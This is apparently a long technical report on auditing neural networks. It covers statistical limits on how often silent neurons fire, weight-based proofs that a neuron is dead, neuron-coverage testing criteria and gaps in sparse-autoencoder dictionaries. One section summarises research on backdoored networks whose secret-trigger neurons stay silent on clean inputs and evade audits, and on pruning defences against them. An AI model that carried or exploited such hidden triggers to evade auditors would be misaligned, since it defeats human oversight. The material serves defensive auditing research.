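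### How much a silent sample proves

Suppose that a neuron fires on a share p of all tokens from some source, and that an auditor tests it on N tokens drawn independently from that source. It misses each token with probability 1 − p, so the probability that it stays silent throughout is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If p is large, this probability is tiny, and silence is good evidence against such a p. By convention, the auditor rejects any p that would make silence less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that survives satisfies e^(−pN) = 0.05, which gives

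p = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

If a neuron never fires in a sample of N independent tokens, the 95% upper confidence limit on its firing rate is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 million tokens, the limit is 150 firings per billion tokens, and the true rate may be anywhere from zero up to that limit. Because the limit is inversely proportional to N, an auditor who wanted to show that a neuron fires less than once per billion tokens would need to see no firings in a sample of 3 billion.

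#### Many neurons at once

The rule applies to one neuron chosen in advance, but an auditor usually checks a whole model. Suppose a million neurons all fired at exactly 1.5 in 10 million. About 50,000 of them would stay silent through the sample by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that the limit holds for every neuron at once, the auditor can divide the 5 per cent risk of error equally among them. Each neuron then gets a risk of 0.05/1,000,000, and the limit becomes

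p = −ln(0.00000005)/N ≈ 16.8/N.

For 20 million tokens, that is about 8.4 in 10 million. Covering a million neurons makes the limit less than six times looser than it would be for one, because the limit depends on the risk only through its logarithm.

Neurons that rarely fire individually can still fire often as a group. A neuron with firing rate p stays silent through a sample of N tokens with probability e^(−pN), so on average it adds p·e^(−pN) to the activity that the sample misses. This product is largest when p = 1/N, where it equals about 0.37/N. For a million neurons and 20 million tokens, the silent neurons would together fire at most about 0.018 times per token on new text from the same source, or about once every 54 tokens. The total would approach this maximum only if every neuron had a rate close to one in 20 million, so the real total is probably much lower.

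#### Tokens from the same passage

Neighbouring tokens are not independent. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* notes that the same neurons tend to be active throughout a passage. A neuron that responds to Icelandic poetry, for instance, might fire 200 times in one poem and never in the next thousand documents.

To allow for this, the auditor can treat passages, instead of tokens, as the independent draws. If the sample contains M passages and none of them made the neuron fire, the rule of three limits the share of passages that would do so to 3/M. Let m be the average number of times the neuron fires in a passage that activates it. If the passages are of equal length, the limit per token is then

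p ≤ 3m/N.

For the poetry neuron, with m = 200 and N = 20 million, the limit is 3 firings in 100,000 tokens, which is 200 times the original limit. An auditor can't estimate m from a sample in which the neuron never fires, so it's safer to state the limit in passages. If the 20 million tokens came in passages of 2,048 tokens, there would be about 9,800 passages, and the auditor could conclude only that fewer than about 1 passage in 3,300 activates the neuron.

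A neuron's response may also depend on a token's position. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that fire only at the first few positions in a text. A sample of 9,800 passages contains only 9,800 first tokens, however long the passages are.

#### A different source of text

The limit holds only for the source that supplied the sample. If a topic is 100 times as common among a model's users as it was in the sample, a neuron that responds only to that topic may fire 100 times as often as the limit allows. If the topic was absent from the source, the sample sets no limit. A secret trigger is usually absent from the source, and whoever knows it can use it as often as they like.

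Before relying on the limit, an auditor can at least check whether a longer sample from the same source would make more neurons fire. One way is to split the sample in two and count the neurons that were silent in the first half but fired in the second. Chaudhry and colleagues calculate a similar figure, the recovery rate, for the latents of their sparse autoencoders over consecutive windows of 10 to 50 million tokens. Their autoencoders continue training between windows, so some of the latents that recover may have changed. A finished model's weights are fixed, so any neuron that fires only in the second half must have been able to fire all along.

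### Proving from the weights that a neuron is dead

In most transformers, the model normalises the input to an MLP block, which limits how large a neuron's pre-activation can be. After layer normalisation has rescaled a list of d numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Write u for the rescaled list, g for the gains, β for the biases and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. A neuron with weights w and its own bias b then has the pre-activation

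w·(g ⊙ u + β) + b = (g ⊙ w)·u + w·β + b.

Only the first term on the right varies with the input. The entries of u have a variance of 1, so their squares add up to d, and the length of u is √d. (In practice it is very slightly less, because the software adds a small constant to prevent division by zero.) The entries also have a mean of zero, so subtracting the same number from every entry of g ⊙ w doesn't change its product with u. We can therefore replace g ⊙ w with P(g ⊙ w), where P subtracts the mean. Since the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths,

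pre-activation ≤ √d · ‖P(g ⊙ w)‖ + w·β + b.

If the right-hand side is negative, a ReLU neuron is dead, and the auditor has proved this without running the model on any text.

For example, suppose a neuron has d = 4, weights (1, −1, 0, 0), gains of 1 and normalisation biases of 0. The weights already have a mean of zero and their length is √2, so the first term of the bound is 2√2, or about 2.83. If the neuron's bias is −3, its pre-activation can never exceed −0.17, so it is dead. If the bias is −2.5, the bound is 0.33, and the test doesn't show whether the neuron is dead.

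Passing the test proves that a neuron is dead, but a dead neuron can still fail it. The bound allows for an input that points in exactly the direction the neuron responds to most strongly, and the earlier layers may never produce one. Suppose that, in the example with a bias of −2.5, the earlier layers always make the second entry at least as large as the first. The neuron's pre-activation then never rises above −2.5, so the neuron is dead, but it fails the test because the test doesn't account for the earlier layers. The optimisation program of Serra and colleagues does account for them, but it requires much more computation.

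In a wide layer, the test probably misses most dead neurons. If u pointed in random directions, the first term of the pre-activation would have a standard deviation of about ‖P(g ⊙ w)‖. The constant part, w·β + b, would typically have to be more than about 5.3 standard deviations below zero for a neuron to stay silent through 20 million such inputs. It would have to be 64 standard deviations below zero for the neuron to pass the test in a layer of width 4,096. Real activations don't point in random directions, so these figures are only a guide, but a great many neurons could fall between the two thresholds, where they would be silent on any realistic sample but the test couldn't prove them dead.

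For many newer models, the test can't prove that a neuron never fires. Models with Llama's design do not subtract the mean when they normalise and have no biases in these layers, so the upper bound on a neuron's pre-activation is √d · ‖g ⊙ w‖, which is never negative. If some normalised input gives the neuron a negative pre-activation, the opposite input gives it a positive one. Whether the neuron can fire in practice depends entirely on what the earlier layers can produce.

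The same reasoning gives a test for experts. In gpt-oss-20b, the router scores each expert with a weighted sum of the normalised input plus a bias. The score of expert i can exceed that of expert j by at most

√d · ‖g ⊙ (wᵢ − wⱼ)‖ + bᵢ − bⱼ.

If this is negative for at least four other experts, those experts always outrank expert i, so the router can never pick it. As with neurons, an expert that does not meet this condition may still never be picked on any real text.

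### Silent neurons that respond to a hidden trigger

In a backdoored network, someone has tampered with the training so that the network makes a mistake when the input contains a secret trigger, but otherwise behaves normally. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied three such networks in *Fine-Pruning*. A face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. A spoken-digit recogniser gave the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise. A traffic-sign classifier misclassified signs that had a sticky note on them.

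They tested whether removing inactive neurons would disable the backdoors. They ran each network on clean inputs, which contained no trigger, and recorded the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer. Then they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and tracked the network's accuracy on clean inputs and how often the trigger worked.

At first, removing neurons affected neither accuracy on clean inputs nor the trigger's success rate. These neurons did not fire on clean or triggered inputs. Next, the researchers reached neurons that the trigger activated but clean inputs did not, and the trigger began to fail while accuracy held steady. Eventually they reached neurons needed for clean inputs, and accuracy fell. The trigger's success rate dropped sharply only after they had removed between 68 and 82 per cent of the layer.

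On clean inputs alone, a useless neuron and a trigger detector can look the same. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't tell when the backdoor is gone, so they have to keep removing neurons until accuracy starts to fall. Liu and colleagues stopped once accuracy had fallen by more than 4 per cent. They also fine-tuned the networks on clean inputs, with and without pruning them first. The table gives the trigger's success rate in each case.

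| Network | No defence | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone worked poorly, as the zero-gradient argument predicts for trigger neurons that are silent on clean inputs. The face network was an exception, perhaps because some of its trigger neurons fired slightly on clean inputs or because changes in other layers were enough to break the backdoor. The figures for traffic signs look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, while the other two backdoors had to produce a particular one.

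All three networks were convolutional, used ReLU and processed images or sound, and Liu and colleagues caution that their defence may not work on other designs. Anyone applying it to a language model with SiLU would first have to decide what counts as inactive. Hidden behaviour can also depend on neurons that are active on ordinary inputs, and removing silent neurons would not remove it.

### Deleting silent neurons before deployment

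These experiments suggest deleting every neuron that stayed silent during the audit as a simple precaution. For ReLU neurons, this doesn't change the model's output on the tested inputs, and it makes the auditor's account correct on more inputs. In the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 10), deleting the second neuron would make the account "f(x) = x" correct at x = 12 too, because the model would have changed to match it. Deletion also prevents silent neurons from being given new functions or revived by later training.

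Any harm from deleting silent neurons would appear on inputs that the sample didn't include. If many of OPT's silent neurons detect rare words, deleting them could remove information about an uncommon disease or a little-used programming language. Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the loss, because a neuron that fires at the rule-of-three limit for 20 million tokens has only about a 14 per cent chance of firing during a test of a million tokens.

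#### Evidence from pruning experts

The best evidence on how much this harms recent language models comes from developers who remove little-used experts to save memory. Most of these experts fire sometimes, so removing them is a harsher test than deleting neurons that never fired. The experiments also show how much the result depends on the calibration data, the text developers use to decide what to remove.

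Removing many of a model's experts can leave its test scores almost unchanged. *REAP the Experts* (2025) describes removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 with almost no loss on code-generation tasks. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), Salim, Wu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b could lose about half its experts and still match its original scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. They used only 64 text samples to choose which experts to keep, and larger sets brought no consistent improvement.

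The tests behind that last result covered common school and university subjects, so they don't show that a small sample is enough to tell which parts of a model matter. Salim and colleagues point out that general calibration data favours general experts over specialists. A model could lose a specialist in some obscure field without any effect on these scores.

When researchers varied the calibration data, the results changed. Salim and colleagues' pruned model scored 0.408 on a mathematics test and 0.585 on general knowledge when they chose experts using mathematics problems, and 0.389 and 0.617 when they used ordinary web text. English calibration text worked well for seven languages under moderate pruning, but scores fell faster when they removed more experts. *OMP-MoE* (2026) also found that which experts are worth keeping in Qwen3-30B-A3B depends on the calibration data. With half the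 experts removed, a version calibrated on mathematics scored slightly higher than the full model on mathematics problems (0.898 against 0.891), while a version calibrated on code scored a little lower than the full model on programming (0.896 against 0.933).

Even within one subject, low activity can be a poor guide to whether a unit matters. Researchers studying DeepSeek-V2-Lite measured how often the router picked each expert on mathematics problems and kept only the most active 75 per cent. Performance on mathematical reasoning still fell by more than 10 per cent. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* concludes that the little-used experts hold specialised skills that some problems need.

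Black Sheep AI's *Data-Free Per-Expert Mixed-Precision Quantization for 512-Expert Mixture-of-Experts Models* reports an even larger effect. Removing 5 per cent of experts caused a 13-fold rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In another version, the company removed 3.6 per cent of experts and stored a further 11.6 per cent at very low precision, and perplexity rose by only 0.5 per cent. The differences between these two results, and between them and the results for models that lost half their experts, suggest that how experts are chosen matters at least as much as how many are removed. Black Sheep AI concludes that it is not safe to delete an expert based only on how often it is active.

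#### When deletion makes sense

Deleting a provably dead neuron loses no capability and removes no hidden behaviour, because the neuron could never have fired. The only safety benefit is that later training can't revive it. For a neuron that was merely silent on a sample, the case for deletion depends on how closely the sample resembles the model's future inputs. A network that reads postcodes from envelopes receives similar inputs every day, and its developer can collect a sample to match. Users ask a general-purpose language model about almost anything, so it has far more rare knowledge that deletion could remove.

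Some of that rare knowledge may matter for safety. A neuron that fires only on an unusual kind of dangerous request might help make the model refuse it. A developer who deletes silent neurons would therefore have to repeat the safety tests on the altered model, using inputs from outside the sample used to pick the neurons. Wang and colleagues also advise caution, because few of the neurons inactive on one question stay inactive on the rest.

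A developer could instead keep the silent neurons and record each time one fires after release. This preserves the rare knowledge and gives the auditor the inputs the sample lacked. It wouldn't stop a trigger from working the first time, and the records could be long. By the worst-case estimate above, a million neurons tested on 20 million tokens could produce one firing every 54 tokens, and most would probably be harmless responses to rare words.

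## Whether counting activated units measures coverage

An auditor who records which neurons fired during testing can calculate the percentage that fired. This is similar to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests have executed, and researchers proposed a version for neural networks in 2017. However, a network can reach 100 per cent after very little testing.

### Neuron coverage

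Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. Ordinary code coverage is little use for networks because their behaviour depends mostly on learned weights, not on which lines of code run. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run.

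Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula equivalent to

neuron coverage = |{n ∈ H : some x in T activates n}| / |H|,

where H is the set of hidden neurons (those between the input and the output) and T is the set of test inputs. A ReLU neuron usually counts as activated if its output is above zero, though some researchers set a higher threshold. With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage is 100 per cent minus the percentage of neurons that never fire on T.

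A small network from the same paper shows how the count works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each, with no biases. The pre-activations in the first layer are

4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂.

If that layer outputs a, b and c, the pre-activations in the second are

2a − 7b + c, 3a + 6b − 5c and −a + 4b + 9c.

On the input (0, 1), the first layer outputs (1, 0, 1) and the second outputs (3, 0, 8). Four of the six neurons fire, so neuron coverage is 67 per cent. On (0, −1), the layers output (0, 2, 0) and (0, 12, 8), so the other two neurons fire. Together the two tests reach 100 per cent coverage, but x₁ is zero in both, so changing the weight of 4 on x₁ to 400 would not change either result.

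Pei and colleagues also built a tool that searches for inputs with high neuron coverage. It takes several networks trained for the same task and repeatedly adjusts an input to make the networks disagree and inactive neurons fire. The tool found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network steered towards a guardrail after the researchers slightly darkened an image. Its inputs also covered about 34 per cent more neurons than the same number of random inputs. But the tool searched for both disagreement and neuron coverage, so its success doesn't show that searching for coverage alone would find errors.

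### How easily tests reach 100 per cent

Later experiments showed that full neuron coverage often takes very few inputs. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, credits Sun and colleagues with showing that 25 random inputs can activate nearly every neuron. In LeNet-1, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Sekhon needed only two inputs, because most images activate all of its neurons. The search continued to turn up errors after neuron coverage had reached 100 per cent. (Sekhon counted disagreements between networks as errors, and notes that this method wrongly flags some correct answers and misses mistakes that all the networks share.)

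A set of tests can also reach full neuron coverage without revealing any errors. Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten digit-recognition networks, and a few of the tests that revealed no error were enough to reach high neuron coverage.

Tests can activate a high percentage of a large model's neurons and still leave many untested. If they activate 99.9 per cent of a million neurons, 1,000 never fire, and one of those could detect a secret trigger. A list of the silent neurons is therefore more useful to an auditor than the percentage.

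### Finer criteria

Researchers responded with stricter criteria, most of which depend on how strongly a neuron fires or how it behaves in relation to other neurons.

| Criterion | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| Multisection coverage | Produce an output in every section of each neuron's range on the training data |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron's output outside that range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push each neuron's output above the top of that range |
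| Top neuron coverage | Make each neuron one of the most active in its layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | Show that switching one neuron on or off can switch a neuron in the next layer |

Sun and colleagues based sign-sign coverage on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule for testing the most critical aviation software. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In the six-neuron network, the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −0.1) provide such a test for one pair of neurons. From the first input to the second, the only neuron in the first layer that switches on is the first one, and the pre-activation of the first neuron in the second layer rises from −14 to 6.4.

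In the ten digit-recognition networks, tests written for sign-sign coverage covered 87 to 100 per cent of neuron pairs. In 6 to 19 per cent of the test pairs, a small change to an image revealed an error by changing the network's answer. Errors were therefore still common in networks with nearly complete coverage.

### A study of transformer language models

Most of this research used image classifiers, but *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven criteria on the transformer language models Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), T5 (220 million) and BERT (110 million). The four classification tasks were to identify the topic of a news story, judge the sentiment of a review, decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. Llama-2 and T5 also did translation and summarisation.

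The criteria were neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, a criterion based on cause and effect between neurons, and two versions of a layer-wise criterion called NLC. Using three thresholds for neuron coverage and three numbers of sections for multisection coverage gave 11 settings in total, or 33 configurations across the three models.

Neuron coverage depended heavily on the threshold. The same ordinary inputs covered 96.6 per cent of Llama-2's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 37.1 per cent at 0.75. In BERT, coverage was already 100 per cent at 0.25, so no further test could raise it.

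The researchers also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which can hide brief activity. For example, a neuron that outputs 20 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest averages only 0.2. Their counts include attention outputs as well as MLP neurons, so they are not directly comparable with the counts of silent neurons in OPT.

#### Errors and noise

The first experiment tested whether inputs that reveal errors raise coverage more than harmless ones. Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and made small changes to their words or spelling. Some of these changes altered the model's answer. In one pair of questions, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed the answer, but misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not.

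Adding the error-revealing inputs raised coverage under nearly every criterion, but the harmless inputs raised it almost as much. The average difference between the two increases was about 0.3 percentage points (the results section gives both 0.32 and 0.28). The largest gap for neuron coverage was in Llama-2 at a threshold of 0.75, where error-revealing inputs added 4.1 points and harmless inputs added 1.9. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so the effect seems real, but it is too small to help an auditor tell whether a set of tests has found errors.

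The inputs with harmless changes may still have been good tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that coverage differs from the ability to reveal errors, since a test set made up entirely of unusual cases might find many errors and cover little else. In their experiment with image classifiers, they planted 101 faults. Ordinary test images detected 44, and images with small changes that didn't change the original network's answer detected 46.

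#### Variety

The criteria worked better for telling varied test sets from less varied ones. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original inputs with two less varied sets, made by repeatedly altering a small sample of the originals. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 26 of the 33 configurations, and in 18 of the 22 on translation and summarisation. Plain neuron coverage failed mainly at low thresholds, where all three sets activated nearly every neuron.

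Coverage also tracked the balance between classes in 30 of 33 configurations. In BERT at a threshold of 0.75, 2,500 inputs from one class covered 59.0 per cent of neurons. Adding another 2,500 from that class raised coverage to 67.5 per cent, while adding 2,500 from a second class instead raised it to 83.0 per cent.

The class-balance result is stronger because it is clear which set contains more classes. The other comparison assumes that sets made from a small sample are less varied, which Kim and colleagues dispute in an earlier study with the same design. They found that 100 well-chosen images could preserve most of the variety in a set of 10,000, as measured by the network's activations. Some of the seven failures in the language-model study might therefore have occurred because the expected order was wrong, not because the criteria were.

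#### Searching for errors

In the last experiment, Ren and colleagues randomly edited 1,000 starting texts, for example by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense. In the guided searches, they kept any edited text that increased coverage and edited it further. The table shows how many of 10,000 edited texts changed the model's answer on the classification tasks.

| Guide for the search | Texts that changed the answer |
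|---|---|
| None (random edits) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the success rate by 4.56 percentage points. This matches the paper's abstract, though its introduction gives 3.35. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 successes in 10,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from boundary and strong activation coverage, which both increase when a neuron's output falls outside its normal range. An auditor who wants to find unusual behaviour may therefore do better looking for extreme activations than trying to make every neuron fire once.

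### When more tests lower the score

NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, has no thresholds. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLC = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|,

where cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) measures how the outputs of neurons i and j vary together across the test inputs. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. Kim and colleagues describe NLC as a state-of-the-art criterion but argue that it doesn't measure coverage at all.

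One problem with NLC, which uses the variance of neuron outputs to measure coverage, is that it can fall when testers add inputs. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another. The variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. When Ren and colleagues added error-revealing inputs, the original version of NLC fell in every model and task they report.

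Yuan and colleagues prevented drops in the score by ignoring tests that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the example, the score is 100 if the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first, and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest.

NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total, so the score barely reflected the other layers. A silent neuron has a covariance of zero with every neuron, but the score doesn't show which neurons are silent or how many there are. Plain neuron coverage is cruder, but it never falls when testers add inputs, and it gives them a list of the neurons they missed.

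### Dead and deactivated code

Aviation engineers have well-established rules for code that their tests never reach. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, developers test a program against its requirements and then check which parts of the code did not run. If they find that a test or requirement is missing, they add it. Otherwise, their response depends on why the code didn't run:

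- **Dead code** is left over from a development mistake. It can't run in any operational configuration and doesn't correspond to any requirement, so developers remove it.
- **Deactivated code** is in the program by design but either never runs or runs only in certain configurations. An example is a function for another model of aircraft. Developers can keep it if they justify its presence and show that it won't run by accident.

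A provably dead neuron resembles dead code because it cannot affect the output and is safe to remove. A neuron that an earlier layer keeps below its threshold most closely resembles deactivated code. In the two-neuron example, the earlier layer limited x to 9 and the neuron needed more than 10. An auditor could cite that limit to justify leaving the neuron in place, but would need to recheck the limit after any further training.

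The comparison with software testing is weaker for neurons that were silent only on a sample. Most of these correspond to code that the tests haven't reached. Programmers usually respond to such code by writing another test, and they can read the code to work out what input would run it. A neuron's weights give its threshold, but it can be very hard to work out what text would make the earlier layers produce an input that exceeds it.

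A larger difference is that the aviation rules depend on requirements, and nobody writes a requirement for an individual neuron. An auditor therefore can't ask whether a silent neuron is there by mistake or by design. A neuron that detects an attacker's trigger serves someone's purpose and can fire, so it is neither dead code nor legitimately deactivated code. Calling all silent neurons "dead" would suggest they are safe to remove, which is true only of neurons an auditor has proved can't fire.

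### Choosing the denominator

Any coverage percentage also depends on which units the auditor counts in the total. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary described earlier had 34 million latents, of which 12 million were live. An auditor who labelled 1.2 million of the live latents would have labelled 3.5 per cent of all latents, or 10 per cent of live ones. The second figure excludes dead latents, so it depends on how long a latent has to be silent before it counts as dead.

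Neither figure measures how much of the model's computation the labels cover. The labelled latents' share of firings could be much higher or lower than either figure. If the labelled 10 per cent of live latents each fire ten times as often as each unlabelled one, they account for 53 per cent of all firings. If they each fire a tenth as often, they account for about 1 per cent. A share of firings isn't a share of computation either, because a latent that fires once may determine the model's answer, and the dictionary leaves out whatever is in the reconstruction error.

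Neuron coverage also depends on which neurons are counted. If 300 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are provably dead, tests can't cover more than 70 per cent of the layer. Removing those 300 from the total is reasonable, because no test could have activated them. But if the 300 were only silent during testing and the other 700 fired, removing the silent ones raises coverage to 100 per cent without any new tests, even though they might be the neurons that needed more attention.

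An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by giving the counts as well as the percentage. For a dictionary, this means reporting the total number of latents, how many fired and on what sample, and how many someone has labelled.

### Silent latents missing from the labels

Software can leave never-firing latents out of the denominator without the auditor noticing. At least one automated labelling tool, Delphi, from the research group EleutherAI, has skipped them without clearly reporting this. A proposed code change was meant to record the omission more clearly.

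Labelling tools sensibly skip latents that never fire, because they usually show a language model some texts on which a latent fires and ask what those texts have in common. But readers can mistake the results for coverage of the whole dictionary. If 4,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 latents never fire, a tool can label every latent it processes and still leave 40 per cent of the dictionary unlabelled.

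The omission can also distort comparisons. Suppose the labels for the 6,000 live latents have an average accuracy score of 0.8, while a second dictionary of the same size has 9,500 live latents and an average of 0.75. The second has far more latents with usable labels, despite its lower average. Its average may be lower because the extra latents respond to rarer things that are harder to describe.

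### Parts and combinations

Even a complete set of accurate labels might not explain how a model's parts work together. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, distinguish structural coverage, which requires an explanation of every part of a model, from compositional coverage, which requires an explanation of every point where the parts combine. Each explanation must include a claim about what the part or combination does and evidence for that claim.

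Merry and colleagues give the example of a medical model in which one part calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure. Someone could explain both parts correctly without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the results. If the two risks are 2 and 5, the answer could be 7 or 10. Structural coverage would be complete either way, so they treat a model as fully explained only when compositional coverage is complete too.

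Neuron coverage has the same gap. Pei and colleagues imagine a network with one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red, which misclassifies a face with a red nose as a car. Ordinary tests would probably not include a picture of a clown, so they would miss the error. Together, a photograph of an ordinary face and one of a red car would activate both neurons, so neuron coverage could be 100 per cent without the clown.

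Sekhon proposed a criterion that takes groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next, and checks whether tests have produced every on-off combination of each pair within the group. Across three digit-recognition networks, ten random inputs covered 30.5 per cent of neurons but 8.9 per cent by this measure. After 550 inputs from a guided search, neuron coverage was 98.5 per cent and coverage by Sekhon's measure was 31 per cent.

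Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. A layer of 64 ReLU neurons has more than 18 billion billion conceivable on-off patterns, and 12 million live latents form about 72 trillion pairs. Many of these may never occur, and an explanation of how a layer combines its inputs can cover many cases. An auditor therefore needs general explanations of how parts combine and tests of the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

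Silent neurons can sometimes help find combinations of features that the tests missed. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on French text, another outputs 1 on legal text, and both otherwise output zero. A neuron in the next layer adds their outputs and has a bias of −1.5, so it fires only on French legal text. If the tests include French novels and English contracts but no French legal text, both earlier neurons fire, the later one stays silent, and its weights show which combination is missing. If the next layer has no such neuron and only adds the two signals to others, every neuron may fire during testing, and the count would not reveal the missing combination.

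## What a dictionary misses when all its entries fire

An SAE with no dead latents can still leave out something the model relies on, because the death rate describes only the latents in the dictionary. Whatever the dictionary lacks ends up in the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ.

### A missing direction

Suppose a layer's activation h has three coordinates, and the rest of the model computes

y = h₁ + 10·ReLU(h₃ − 1).

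The first two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, vary on ordinary text, each with variance 1. The third, h₃, is 4 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest. The dictionary has only two latents. Training aligns them with h₁ and h₂, because using either one for h₃ instead would raise the average squared error from 0.0016 to about 1.

Both latents fire often, so the death rate is zero. The reconstruction is exact on the input (3, 2, 0), but on (3, 2, 4) it is still (3, 2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 4). The model outputs 33 on this second input, but an auditor who knew only the latents would expect 3.

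Explained variance, the usual score for a reconstruction, hardly registers the problem. It is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. In the example it comes to 1 − 0.0016/2.0016, or 99.92 per cent.

### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors of published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B to predict the error from the activation, e ≈ Bh, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on about 97,000 others. In the three-coordinate example, such a matrix predicts the error perfectly by copying h₃ and setting the other coordinates to zero. An error that B can predict is therefore a sign of missing directions.

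In the real SAEs, B predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, which suggests that the SAEs had mostly failed to learn some large groups of directions. The reconstructions were also about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but this alone doesn't explain the result. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

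The errors of larger dictionaries were less predictable, as one would expect if the extra latents captured some of the missing directions. The unpredictable part of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as the dictionary grew, with the number of active latents held fixed. In other layers it fell somewhat.

This may explain why large and small SAEs have large errors on the same text. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single fixed number predicted a larger SAE's error well. On a sample of 100 tokens, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part mostly did not. A larger dictionary is a poor independent check on a smaller one because it tends to have large errors in the same places.

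Nobody knows exactly what the nonlinear error is. Little of it seems to come from the encoder switching latents on and off at the wrong times. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for a better code, total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent and the nonlinear part barely changed. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. They conclude that nonlinear error probably contains fewer unlearned features, although these differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE.

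The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions and added back one part of the error at a time, each part improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so an auditor can't dismiss either part as harmless noise.

### Rare concepts

Real dictionaries are also too small to cover every rare concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tested which concepts had their own latents in three dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short text ending with a concept's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description identified the concept. Claude could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about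 60 per cent of them.

Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 one-word concepts in each of four categories, which were chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of live latents).

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live latents.

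An auditor who chose the dictionary with the lowest share of dead latents would have chosen the one that missed the most concepts. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35 per cent in the one with 4 million and 65 per cent in the one with 34 million. But the largest dictionary still had the most live latents, and it included the rarest concepts.

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. An auditor who reads the labels one at a time could easily overlook such a combination.

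Claude's training text closely resembled the text used for the dictionaries, so this experiment can't show whether a concept has to be common in the model's training text or in the dictionary's. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) varied the SAE's training text while keeping the model fixed. They started with a general SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. They searched a large collection of web pages for passages similar to about 9,200 tokens of physics text, then fine-tuned the SAE on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy on the whole collection.

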